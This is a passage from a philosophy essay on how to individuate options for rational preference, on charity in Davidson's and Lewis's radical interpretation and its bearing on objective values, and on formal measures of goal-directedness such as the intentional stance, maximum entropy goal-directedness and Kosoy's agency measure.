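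If turning down the mountains makes no difference that could justify a preference, Maurice is irrational under both remedies. Under the principle of individuation, *H*ᵣ and *H*ₘ are the same outcome, so his preferences are cyclic again. Under the requirement of indifference, they can be different outcomes, but Maurice must rank them equally, and he doesn't. If staying at home really would be cowardly, and worse for that reason, both remedies allow him to rank the two outcomes differently, and he is rational. Broome regards the two remedies as essentially the same condition.

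Broome was arguing against a view about reason named after David Hume, who thought that a man could rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger, and still not be going against reason. Broome's 1993 chapter *Can a Humean be moderate?* defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational on its own. A moderate Humean adds that some patterns of preference, such as cycles, are irrational, while an extreme Humean does not. Most decision theorists who treat the axioms as the whole of practical rationality are moderate Humeans.

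Broome argues that a moderate Humean can accept neither remedy, because each says that some particular preference is irrational whatever else the agent prefers. Maurice's preference for *H*ᵣ over *H*ₘ is consistent with all his others, so she has no grounds to forbid it. But if she always allows options to be split this way, transitivity no longer restricts preferences between things people can actually choose, so she must either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

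Broome holds that a difference between outcomes can rationally justify a preference if it makes one of them better or worse. If he is right, we need some account of the good before we can list Maurice's options, which is the strong form of the values-first method.

It is often hard to say what such an account would imply. Following a point of Bermúdez's, Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains. He would feel silly doing this after refusing to go up one, so he goes mountaineering. To say whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse, we seem to need to know first whether Maurice can rationally treat the outcomes as different. But under Broome's principle, we were supposed to use the difference in value to decide whether he can. If feeling silly does count, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of certain pairings shouldn't.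 Buchak also reports a more general doubt of Bermúdez's, that the person choosing could not use a ranking by real goodness to decide.

### Choices that nobody could face

James Dreier tried to give transitivity some content without ruling out any single preference. Maurice ranks *H*ᵣ above Rome and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to rank *H*ᵣ above mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because if the alternative is mountaineering, staying at home means turning it down, and that is a different option from *H*ᵣ. Letting him decide which of two invitations to receive doesn't help, since he would then turn down mountaineering when he chose the invitation.

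But Dreier thinks Maurice can imagine the comparison by asking himself whether he would rather stay at home than go mountaineering if staying at home were not cowardly. His preferences are transitive if he would, and irrational if he would not or if he had never noticed the cycle.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But going to Italy, her country's historical rival, when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She has no reason to rank *H*ᵣ above mountaineering, so she fails Maurice's test, though she seems no less rational than he is. Dreier could test every preference of this kind, but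 Mamou objects that this would demand far too much of people. It would be easier to ask Mauricette what bothers her, learn that Rome needs splitting into two options, and test the preferences that follow from that split. But then we have to know something about what she cares about before we know which preferences to test.

Filipović objects that Herb could pass the test. Herb may well prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, and have all the other imaginary preferences he needs. Any cycle could come with a matching set of these. That is true, but many people with cyclic preferences won't have the matching set, so they would fail the test. One example is someone who cares only about price, but whose preferences among three phone contracts are cyclic because of bad arithmetic. Her choices alone could never show that she fails, which is a problem for the choice-first method.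 We would have to ask her, or infer it from what we know about her reasons.

### Properties and complete descriptions

Philip Pettit argues that decision theory takes attitudes to whole prospects as its input, whereas people are motivated by the properties of those prospects. Mamou illustrates this with John, who wants to go to the cinema tonight, although his mother wants to spend the evening with him and would be disappointed. Going to the cinema has one property he likes and one he dislikes. Pettit concludes that we should distinguish outcomes by their properties, and that we have to rely on everyday psychology to do so.

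Properties have a clear advantage over menu labels because they carry over to new cases. If the guest avoids the apple because it is the last one, we can guess what she will do about the last biscuit or the last free chair. Dietrich and List later built a formal model of choice on motivating properties. But without some restriction on what counts as a property, Herb can say he dislikes Fiat's property of being on offer next to Volkswagen. Mamou finds Pettit's appeal to everyday psychology unsupported, but if the aim is to explain what real people do, it's hard to see where else the restriction would come from.

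Mamou answers that decision theory has no emptiness problem, because it was never meant to choose the description. Leonard Savage, who gave the theory one of its standard forms, required the description of a decision to include everything relevant. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, similarly defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. On Mamou's view, every decision problem comes with the assumption that its description is complete in this way. Maurice may say that he cares only about the destination, in which case he is inconsistent, or that he also cares about cowardice, in which case he isn't, but not both. Which of these is true is a question for a separate theory of representation, so a moderate Humean who confines herself to consistency doesn't have to accept or reject Broome's remedies.

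Mamou applies the same division to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the programmes are described in terms of deaths instead, most prefer the gamble to a programme under which 400 people die. The numbers are the same in both versions, but we can call these people inconsistent only if we assume that they regard "200 are saved" and "400 die" as the same outcome.

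Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory leaves open how the options should be represented, as Mamou also concludes. In it, the value of a coarse option is the average of the values of the finer options it covers, weighted by their probabilities, so coarse and fine descriptions are always consistent. Suppose Maurice gives staying at home a value of 8 if it isn't cowardly and 0 if it is, and gives Rome 6 and mountaineering 3. If he thinks cowardice is as likely as not, staying at home is worth 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 0 = 4, and there is no cycle. But Maurice knows which invitation he is turning down, so for him staying at home is worth 8 when the alternative is Rome and 0 when it is mountaineering. The averaging rule connects the 8, the 0 and the 4, but it doesn't settle whether he was entitled to treat staying at home as two different options.

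A complete description may not even be possible. The blog post *Rational Powers in Action II* gives the example of Mary, who prefers apples to pears. We might have to specify fresh apples, since she wouldn't want a stale one. But she might also prefer a succulent pear to a fresh but dry apple. However we specify her preference, someone can think of a case in which she would prefer the opposite.

Filipović's main objection to Mamou is that the agent's interests determine both the description and the ranking. If Herb ranks Fiat high in one place and low in another, he presumably has some reason, and a complete description will include it. So almost any preferences will turn out transitive. To exclude Herb, we would need a theory of representation that lets us overrule him about what is relevant, which would be something like Broome's remedies. Mamou admits that a general argument against Humeanism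 could still succeed at that earlier stage.

The agent's own interests can rule out more than this objection assumes. Herb's only objective was a higher return, and a Fiat share earns the same whether or not he could have bought Volkswagen instead, so by his own standard these are not two different options. If he minds the pairing for its own sake, a higher return isn't his only objective, and his choices, though strange, serve something he cares about. Filipović also considers a Herb who expects Italian shares to do worse than German ones because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War. That is a belief about returns, and we can criticise it as a belief. Because expected returns are numbers, Herb also can't consistently expect Fiat to beat Renault, Renault to beat Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to beat Fiat.

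### Living with the cycle

Filipović would rather describe the options coarsely and give up the requirement that rational preferences always be transitive. Staying at home is the same option whatever Maurice turned down, and the thought of cowardice is one of his reasons for ranking it as he does. Stolen money and a gift of the same amount can still count as different options, because the difference between them doesn't depend on what else was available. Maurice may then have cyclic preferences without being irrational, provided he has a reasonable way to make decisions, such as taking the first option he finds acceptable.

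The usual argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Gustafsson describes a new academic in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because prestige matters more to him than small differences in pay. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the prestige. The dean charges him $20 for each swap to a contract he likes better. After three swaps he has his original contract again and is $60 poorer.

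Someone could do the same to Maurice, even after we split his options. He pays to swap mountaineering for Rome, and pays again to stay at home. Then he is invited to the mountains again, which makes staying at home cowardly, so he pays to go. Broome thinks this is unfair, as if someone stole Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović replies that the exploiter uses no secret knowledge, so transitivity ought to protect people from this if it is to be of practical use. Both have a point, because Maurice does lose money, but the last invitation also made staying at home worse in his own view. Whether he has wasted his money depends on how he weighs money against being a coward.

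Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments, agrees that freely losing money isn't irrational if you don't prefer having more of it. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, goes further, arguing that being money-pumped is irrational because it frustrates desires more basic than the agent's ranking of outcomes. Even then, she thinks, only people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts are required to avoid cycles. On her view, we can't tell whether Maurice should get rid of his cycle until we know what he wants.

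The same is true of Filipović's proposal. He suggests judging ways of making decisions by how well they perform in a given environment, by standards such as accuracy, frugality and efficiency. But a rule for choosing holidays can be accurate only relative to some idea of a good holiday, presumably Maurice's. The proposal also gives up a useful tool, the utility function, which cannot represent a cycle of preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering.

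### True values, the agent's values, or a convention?

For forecasting, a convention for describing the options is enough, and we can choose the one that predicts best. Labelling fruit by whether it is the last piece may help us predict what the guest does with biscuits, even if the label doesn't name anything she values. If a shopper always takes the leftmost tin of tomatoes, "leftmost" belongs in the model, even if she has never noticed the habit and wouldn't pay a penny to have the tin on the left. We can include a feature because it affects her choices without claiming that she cares about it.

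Someone advising the shopper has to decide whether that further claim is true. If the shopper doesn't care where a tin stands, the adviser can tell her that her switches between two brands were arbitrary. This is a requirement of indifference, but it comes from the shopper's own concerns and implies nothing about what is worth wanting. A moderate Humean should be able to accept it. Broome's Humean already thinks that a person's preferences have to be consistent with each other, and she can add that they should be consistent with whatever else the person cares about. Dreier was close to this when he asked whether Maurice cares what he is turning down. In this modest form of the values-first method, the Humean gives up the idea that preferences come first, because she has to know something about a person's values to say what that person's preferences are about.

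Broome could object, correctly, that Herb would still count as rational if he sincerely hated buying a Fiat when he could have bought a Volkswagen. To tell Herb that he is wrong to care about this, we need a view about what is worth caring about, and Broome is right that consistency can't provide one. But we don't need such a view to predict what Herb will buy, explain why, and help him get what he wants.

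It is less clear how an adviser could find out what someone cares about without running into the same problem. She could ask the guest about the apple, or watch what the guest does with biscuits and chairs. But those are choices too, and they also need describing. Leaving the last biscuit is the same kind of behaviour as leaving the last apple only if the guest cares that each is the last one, which is what the adviser was trying to find out.

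## Must an interpreter assume that an agent's values make sense?

Radical interpretation is an extreme version of the adviser's difficulty. The interpreter doesn't speak the stranger's language and has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings all at once from his behaviour. Davidson and Lewis both concluded that the interpreter must assume the stranger's values are roughly sensible.

### One climb, many explanations

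Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, gives the example of a walker who wants to see into the next valley and is choosing between two mountains. The first is an easy climb but may not have the view. The second is harder but certainly has it. The best outcome is to climb the easy mountain and see the valley, and the worst is to climb it and miss the view. If these outcomes have the values 1 and 0, and the walker thinks the easy mountain has the view with probability *p*, then climbing it is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* to her. She should choose it whenever *p* is greater than *v*, the value of climbing the hard mountain.

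Suppose she sets off up the easy mountain. She may be confident of the view (*p* = 0.9) and not mind hard climbs much (*v* = 0.8). Or she may think the view unlikely (*p* = 0.2) but hate hard climbs (*v* = 0.1). Stranger pairs of beliefs and desires also explain her choice. She may dislike views and think this mountain is always in cloud, or care only about mud and believe there is some at the top.

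Watching more of the walker's choices helps. Ramsey's method of asking about gambles can measure the strength of both her beliefs and her desires, but it assumes that the interpreter already knows what the gambles are. If she is gambling on mud and the interpreter thinks she is gambling on something else, the method gives the same numbers but assigns them to the wrong outcomes.

Davidson's interpreter therefore starts with less. He knows only which of the stranger's sentences the stranger would prefer to be true, and understands none of them. He can then use Jeffrey's averaging rule to work out how likely the stranger thinks each sentence is. Anything certain to be true has the value 0, since nobody would give up anything to make it true. A sentence's value if true and its value if false, weighted by their probabilities, must then average 0. If the stranger gives the value 1 to the truth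 of two sentences, but −999 to the falsity of the first and −1/99 to the falsity of the second, the stranger must think the first 99.9 per cent likely and the second 1 per cent likely. In Davidson's example, the first sentence means that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow, and the second that the stranger will find a quarter in the street.

The interpreter doesn't yet know which sentence is about war and which is about coins. To find out, she has to connect sentences with the world. If the stranger becomes confident of a sentence whenever it rains nearby, she guesses that the sentence means that it is raining. In doing so, she assumes that he notices rain and is usually right about it.

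### Charity, from beliefs to values

Her assumption about the rain is an application of the principle of charity, which holds that an interpreter should treat other people as mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson extended it to desires. In an earlier essay he wrote that we look for a theory that makes a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

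Charity about desires has two parts. The interpreter should expect the stranger's preferences to be consistent, so if she meets a cycle like Maurice's, she will suspect that his tastes have changed or that she has miscounted the options. She should also presume that he wants much the same things as she would in his circumstances. Either presumption can be wrong in a particular case, but if she keeps attributing bizarre desires to him, she no longer has grounds for thinking that she has identified what he wants. So she should take the walker to be gambling in the hope of a view, not in the hope of mud.

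Davidson meant this as a requirement for any interpretation, not as advice to be kind or to imagine oneself in another person's place. He concluded that creatures with thoughts and speech "necessarily share their leading values with us".

Davidson also used this argument to explain how we can compare different people's desires, which utility numbers alone don't allow. Suppose a woman is selling her house and wonders which of two buyers wants it more. The economist John Harsanyi held that such questions are factual, because it is bad science to assume a hidden difference between two people who behave alike in every relevant way. Davidson replied that the comparison doesn't help explain how the buyers behave. If we multiplied all of one buyer's utilities by ten, we would still predict the same offers. On his own account, the seller had to relate each buyer's desires to her own to work out what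 the buyers wanted, so she has a basis for comparing those desires before she asks who wants the house more.

This does not seem to give her a common scale. She may know that both buyers want a garden and dread debt, as she does, and still have no reason to count their dread as equal. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, suggests that the facts that determine an agent's desires should include how good or bad things feel to that agent. This looks more promising, provided that feelings can be compared between agents.

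### What makes it true that Karl wants something?

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his whole history and the state of every particle in his body. Lewis uses her to ask what makes it true that Karl has one set of beliefs and desires rather than another, or as he puts it, "how do the facts determine these facts?"

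He answers with six principles, four of which concern language. The meanings we assign to Karl's sentences should make him and his companions mostly truthful, and a finite set of rules should generate those meanings. What Karl is disposed to say should normally reveal what he believes. His beliefs and desires should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Under the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. The movement he makes should have the highest expected utility of all those he could make. Lewis means purely physical movements, such as fingers tracing a path across paper. Calling this "signing a cheque" would already assume something about Karl's intentions.

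The remaining principle, charity, is that Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire. Lewis anticipated the complaint that this "ought" reflects only our own opinion, and asked in reply whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. Karl needn't want exactly what we want, but a single set of basic values must be able to produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly his desires given his beliefs. If everyone values health but only Karl believes that cold baths prevent colds, only Karl will want cold baths. Lewis also allowed for upbringing, which might have taught Karl to like raw eel.

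Lewis later put more weight on this principle, because absurd beliefs and desires can make someone's behaviour perfectly rational. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he required an interpretation to give Karl attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived his life. We should therefore say that Karl has a basic desire for a long life, rather than a desire for a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. If he was born on a Tuesday, both desires would lead him to do the same things to stay alive.

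In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) argues that critics exaggerate how much rationality Lewis demanded. Lewis knew that people take shortcuts and make mistakes, and he thought everyday psychology allowed for this by ascribing to people only "a modicum of rationality in our acting, believing, and desiring".

### A saucer of mud and a silent radio

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) contains the best-known example of a desire that seems to make no sense. A man says he wants a saucer of mud. Asked what for, he says that he doesn't want it for anything and just wants it. A patient listener would try to find out what he sees in it, asking whether the mud stands for something, feels nice, or is simply something to call his own. If he says no to every question, Anscombe thinks, we no longer understand what he means by saying that he wants it.

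In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn describes a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn argues that this disposition gives the man no reason to turn on a radio. He thinks desires can give us reasons only if they involve seeing something good in what we desire.

If preferences are dispositions of the kind Guala describes, the man does prefer radios to be on. We can assign 1 to "on" and 0 to "off" and predict what he will do in an electrical shop. If preferences are also meant to explain choices, then how he goes about turning radios on matters too. If his hand moves by reflex, "preference" is the wrong word. But suppose he buys batteries for a dead radio, misses lunch to reach another, and stops trying when he learns that a third is a cardboard model. He is then acting on information and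 giving up one thing for another, and it would be odd to deny that he has a preference just because he can't say what is good about radios being on.

He has no reason for his ranking. The case shows that someone can have a preference that reflects nothing else he cares about, which is a problem for anyone hoping to infer his values from his choices. An adviser who discovered the preference would still have to ask the man whether he would rather not have it.

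Lewis made a concession that helps with such people when he admitted, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. If the state that drives one man towards mud is the same sort that drives others towards food and friends, we have grounds for calling it a desire, however peculiar its object.

### From interpretation to objective values

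Davidson thought interpretation could show more than that people's values are alike. He had argued that most of our beliefs about the world must be true, because nobody could interpret us otherwise. Myers (2020), in *Finding Value in Davidson*, asks whether a similar argument could answer someone who doubts that there are objective values. Pascal Engel, largely following Myers, sets out the argument in Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017). Interpreters must work from public evidence. What an attitude is about depends on the person's other attitudes, so an interpreter has to find the person largely coherent and share many true beliefs with him. The beliefs of people we can interpret must therefore be mostly similar to ours and mostly correct. If the same holds for desires, their values must also be mostly similar to ours, correct and objective.

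One doubt is whether desires cohere as beliefs do. Someone who believes that a cloud is passing over the sun presumably also believes that solid-looking things can block light. But as Engel points out, someone who wants ice cream need not want strawberry ice cream or an ice cream cake.

Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, raises a more damaging objection. The interpreter could work out the sentence about rain because beliefs are supposed to match the world, but desires are supposed to change it. Farmers want rain most during a drought, so an interpreter who matched their desires to their surroundings would conclude that they want dry fields. The interpreter instead has to work out what they want by asking which desires would make sense of their behaviour given their beliefs. This requires her to share many of their beliefs, but not obviously their desires.

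Myers answers by applying the argument to normative beliefs, which are beliefs about what there is reason to do. Because these are beliefs, charity should apply to them directly. He adds that people's desires generally respond to their normative beliefs as a whole, even if someone sometimes acts against one of them.

Myers supports this with the example of a chess player who wants to win. If wanting to win were just a disposition to do whatever made winning more likely, the player would seek out weak opponents or try to unnerve strong ones, but he isn't even slightly inclined to do either. He wants to win because he thinks it worthwhile to develop the skills that chess requires, and unnerving people doesn't develop them.

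Ludwig replies that we can explain this with ordinary decision theory. Suppose the player gives a value of 10 to improving his skills and no separate value to winning. If fair play has an 80 per cent chance of improving them and unnerving his opponent has a 10 per cent chance, fair play has an expected value of 8 and unnerving his opponent has an expected value of 1. His belief that skill is worthwhile may simply express his desire for it. Ludwig points out that Davidson himself once wrote that value judgements express desires and similar attitudes.

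The chess player example can't settle this, since both accounts predict that he will play fair. But Myers needs normative beliefs to be more than expressions of desire. If they aren't, discovering that a stranger shares our normative beliefs is just discovering that he shares our desires, and Ludwig's objection applies again.

The other doubt is whether values could be objective at all. Davidson took a judgement to be objective if its truth doesn't depend on who makes it. He thought it a mistake to ask where in the world values are, as many philosophers have, because properties don't have locations. Some things are green even though greenness isn't anywhere. He also expected people who understood each other, and had all the other facts straight, to agree on their basic values.

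### Does the interpreter need correct values?

Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, accepts Davidson's account of interpretation but thinks much less follows from it than Davidson did. The values an interpreter most needs are formal ones, such as consistency, attention to evidence, and doing what one thinks best. Davidson himself said that fairness, justice and social welfare have no special role in working out what people want. Communists, liberals and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice, and we can understand them without knowing which of them is right.

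Getting the other facts right would not always settle people's disputes about values either. Whether it is right to pay someone a compliment may depend on whether it will do him good, which is another question of value. Two people may also use "justice" with slightly different standards in mind. Even if we say that they therefore mean different things by the word, they still have to decide which standard to live by.

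Lillehammer quotes the philosopher Susan Hurley, who holds that assumptions about value limit which attitudes are intelligible, not which are correct. Anscombe gives another example that shows the difference. A Nazi who is about to die spends his last hour killing Jews, and says that this befits a Nazi. Anscombe counts this as a real answer to the question of what he sees in it, which the man with the mud couldn't give. We can understand the answer even though it is monstrous. A historian who attributed decent values to him would get him wrong. To understand him, she needs to know what it is to be loyal to a cause, and perhaps to care about some things herself, but she doesn't need to think he had any reason to kill anyone.

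Davidson could reply, probably rightly, that her grasp of loyalty is the common ground he had in mind, but that common ground is not enough to support his conclusion about objective values. Someone who thinks gambling is a waste of life can learn what gamblers enjoy about it by comparing it with excitements of her own. She and the gambler share enough to understand each other, but that doesn't show that either of them is right about gambling.

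Alien goals are harder to interpret because we may have nothing to compare them with. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could speak, we could not understand it. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* attributes this to lions having different interests from ours, and argues that a correct interpretation of the lion should reflect the lion's interests. Davidson held that if we could not in principle understand a creature in terms of our own beliefs and values, it would not have thoughts in our sense. This seems too strong. We can learn what a lion wants from how it stalks and what it does when it succeeds. Our own hunger helps us understand the lion, but if a creature had no needs like ours, guessing that it wanted what we want would mislead us. We would do better to assume only that its actions serve some goal, and to find out which by changing its circumstances.

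### A rule for finding out, or part of having a mind?

An argument from charity to objective values works only if charity is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. If charity is only a good way to find out what people want, then assuming that a stranger likes food is like assuming that his heart is on the left. The assumption is usually right, but it doesn't make it true that he likes food, and it can't show that food is worth liking.

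Interpretationism, the view that what an agent believes and wants is whatever the correct interpretation attributes to it, still has defenders. In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Robert Williams argues that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent's dispositions to act most reasonable in the light of its experience. On his view, facts about what is reasonable help to determine what an agent wants, so we can't discover the agent's desires first and leave questions about reasons until later. Siantonas (2023) proposes instead that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent best disposed to know things.

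Interpretationists have to say who the interpreter is. If what Maya wants depended on the interests of whoever was interpreting her, what that person wanted would depend on someone else's interests, and so on. Williams raises this objection to a literal reading of Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which we treat something as having beliefs and desires because it is useful to do so. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* replies that the interpreter should be ideal, with no quirks and no limits on what she can know. We shouldn't deny that a creature has a goal just because the goal doesn't appeal to us, any more than we should deny that bees see ultraviolet just because we can't.

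The best argument for interpretationism comes from cases like Karl's desire for a long life. If two interpretations fit every physical fact, no further discovery could show that the more charitable one was wrong. Either its being more reasonable helps to make it true, or there is no fact about which desire Karl has. But we can reject the desire involving Mondays because it is needlessly complicated, without deciding whether long life is good. Simplicity won't rule out the walker's desire for mud, since wanting mud is no more complicated than wanting a view, but more evidence might. If she walks past every puddle on the way up and takes out a camera at the top, we can reject the interpretation that she wants mud.

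Some rival theories of the mind do without charity. On causal theories, what a mental state is about depends on its regular connections with things in the world, which an observer could study without asking whether they make the agent reasonable. If such a theory worked for desires, we could use it to conclude that the walker wants mud even if we saw nothing good in it.

Some odd interpretations remain possible even if we prefer simple ones and observe more of the agent's behaviour. A man who loses every game of chess he plays may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Researchers who model behaviour face the same choice when they try to separate a planner from a reward function. We would normally say that the man wants to win, partly because most people do. We could learn that fact about people without judging whether winning is worth wanting.

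## Can agency be measured before the agent's goal is known?

We could ask whether the man at the chessboard is trying to do anything at all before deciding whether he wants to win or to lose, since someone who moved the pieces at random would also lose most games. If we could measure how goal-directed his behaviour is without first naming his goal, the choice-first method could begin with agency and leave his values until later.

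### The lectern that wants to stay put

Dennett's test for agency is the intentional stance, which he set out in *Intentional Systems* (1971). In *True Believers* (1981), he describes it as treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett thinks that if this reliably predicts much of the thing's behaviour, it has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

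In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner answers the phone and asks the caller, who is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour, to pick up some wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian who knew the position of every particle could predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. He thinks the Martian would miss a real pattern, since many other movements would have led to the same dinner.

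The lectern in Dennett's lecture room is a harder case. Suppose we say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett still doesn't count the lectern as a believer, because we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to match.

We can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function. If we assign a utility of 1 to the exact sequence of things a system did and 0 to every other sequence, the system has maximised its utility, whether it is a chess grandmaster or a stone. Even Ana's inconsistent purchases maximise a utility function over whole shopping histories that gives hers the top score. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a similar result for systems that respond to inputs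 and act partly at random. Every such system can be interpreted in at least one way as pursuing a goal as well as possible, though the interpretation may be trivial.

So finding a goal that fits a system's behaviour is no evidence of agency. To turn Dennett's idea into a measurement, researchers have to restrict the goals they consider or give some of them less weight.

### How much does a goal help us predict?

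*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of predicting a system's behaviour, one that assumes it pursues a goal and one that assumes it acts at random. The difference in how accurately they predict is a single number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it, we need to know how likely the system is to take each action in each situation, and have access to its environment. We also have to choose which variables count as its decisions and which utility function to test.

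In their example, a mouse observes whether some cheese is to its left or its right, then moves one way or the other. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Since an agent can pursue a goal badly, the comparison isn't only with a perfect cheese-seeker. For every average utility the mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in other respects. For a single decision, this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(*βU*), where *U* is the action's expected utility. At *β* = 0 the policy is random, and as *β* grows it goes for the cheese more and more reliably. The score is

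MEG = the maximum over *β* of the average of [log₂ *p*(action) − log₂(1/*n*)],

where *p* is the probability the policy gives to the action the mouse takes, *n* is the number of actions available, and the average is over what the mouse actually does. When there are several decisions, we add up their scores.

If the mouse always takes the cheese, the best policy predicts every move with certainty, and the score is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. If the mouse takes the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best policy also takes it 80 per cent of the time, and the score is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 1, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.69 and 0.19 for the first two scores. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because a negative *β* predicts its moves perfectly.

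If we don't know the goal, we can calculate the score for every utility function in some class and keep the highest. If the only thing that can matter to the mouse is whether it gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try, since it may want the cheese, want to avoid it, or not care. We can then measure its goal-directedness without knowing whether it likes cheese, but only because we have already assumed that cheese is what might matter to it.

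MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. For the version with an unknown goal, they trained a small neural network to find the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent's moves. As they made those moves more random, both scores fell almost to zero.

They then enlarged the goal from one square to four for agents that acted optimally. The score for the known goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well when the goal is larger, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to. The score for an unknown goal stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the reward it was maximising. A high score can therefore be good evidence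 that a system is pursuing some goal, even when the goal inferred in computing the score is wrong.

The measure also can't distinguish ends from means in some cases. Suppose a man's choices today affect his old age only through his bank balance next month. MacDermott and colleagues prove that he must score at least as high for goals about next month's balance as for goals about his old age. A forecaster therefore needn't wait thirty years for evidence, but the scores don't show whether the man cares about money itself or only about what it will buy him later.

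### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent at all. They start with a record of what the system observed and did, a set of possible goals, a set of possible mechanisms, and a prior weight for each. A device follows a rule that links what it observes to what it does, while an agent does whatever best achieves its goal, with occasional errors. If the two are equally likely beforehand,

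P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the probability of the record averaged over all the possible agents, and *D* is its probability averaged over all the possible devices.

Simpler descriptions can get more prior weight. A thermostat is a borderline case, because a description of its mechanism ("start heating when the temperature is too low") is about as simple as a description of its goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). But for a neural network that plays Go well, a description of the mechanism is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

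Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid, where an agent's possible goals were to reach one of four coloured balloons. The possible devices reacted only to their last move and to whatever was in front of them, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It was almost certainly a device when it ran in circles, and the probability that it was a device was 92 per cent when it moved at random.

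Two of the results depended heavily on which goals were allowed. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It was classed as an agent if the model allowed goals to change along the way, and as a device if not. In another run, it turned whenever it met a wall and was classed as a device. A goal of avoiding walls could also explain this, but it wasn't one of the four goals. Orseau and colleagues reasonably point out that a simple reactive rule already explains the behaviour, but their experiment didn't test that rule against a goal of avoiding walls.

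### How many policies would do as well?

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy instead compares a system with randomly chosen policies. Her measure needs the system's policy, a utility function *U*, a distribution from which to draw random policies, and a way to measure complexity. It gives a number of bits:

agency = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well by *U*) − *K*(*U*),

where *K*(*U*) is the length of the shortest program that computes *U*. The same formula can be used to choose between possible goals. Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, explains the penalty for complexity with the example of Alice, who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket. A goal that lists these four things in order fits her choices, but "pick red things" fits them too and is much simpler.

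Suppose Alice chooses twenty times from eight kinds of fruit and vegetable, four of them red, and always takes something red. A random policy would have a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of always picking red, which gives 20 bits. If naming a colour takes 3 bits, subtracting them leaves 17. A random policy would have only a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of matching her exact sequence, which gives 60 bits, but writing out the sequence also takes about 60, so nothing is left.

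This stops working if her choices follow a fixed rule for long enough. Suppose a program 100 bits long generates her exact sequence. The goal "do what this program does" takes about 100 bits to describe however many choices she makes, but each choice adds 3 bits to its score and only 1 bit to the score for red things. After a thousand choices it scores 2,900 bits, against 997 for red things, even though attributing it to Alice means only that she does what she does.

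We can prevent this by drawing the random policies from a distribution that favours simple ones. This distribution would produce Alice's own program with probability around 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, which cancels the advantage of the empty goal. But it would also quite often produce the policy of always taking something red, so there is now little evidence that Alice is an agent. To score highly on this version, a system has to pursue a goal that is easy to state but hard to achieve, such as winning at Go.

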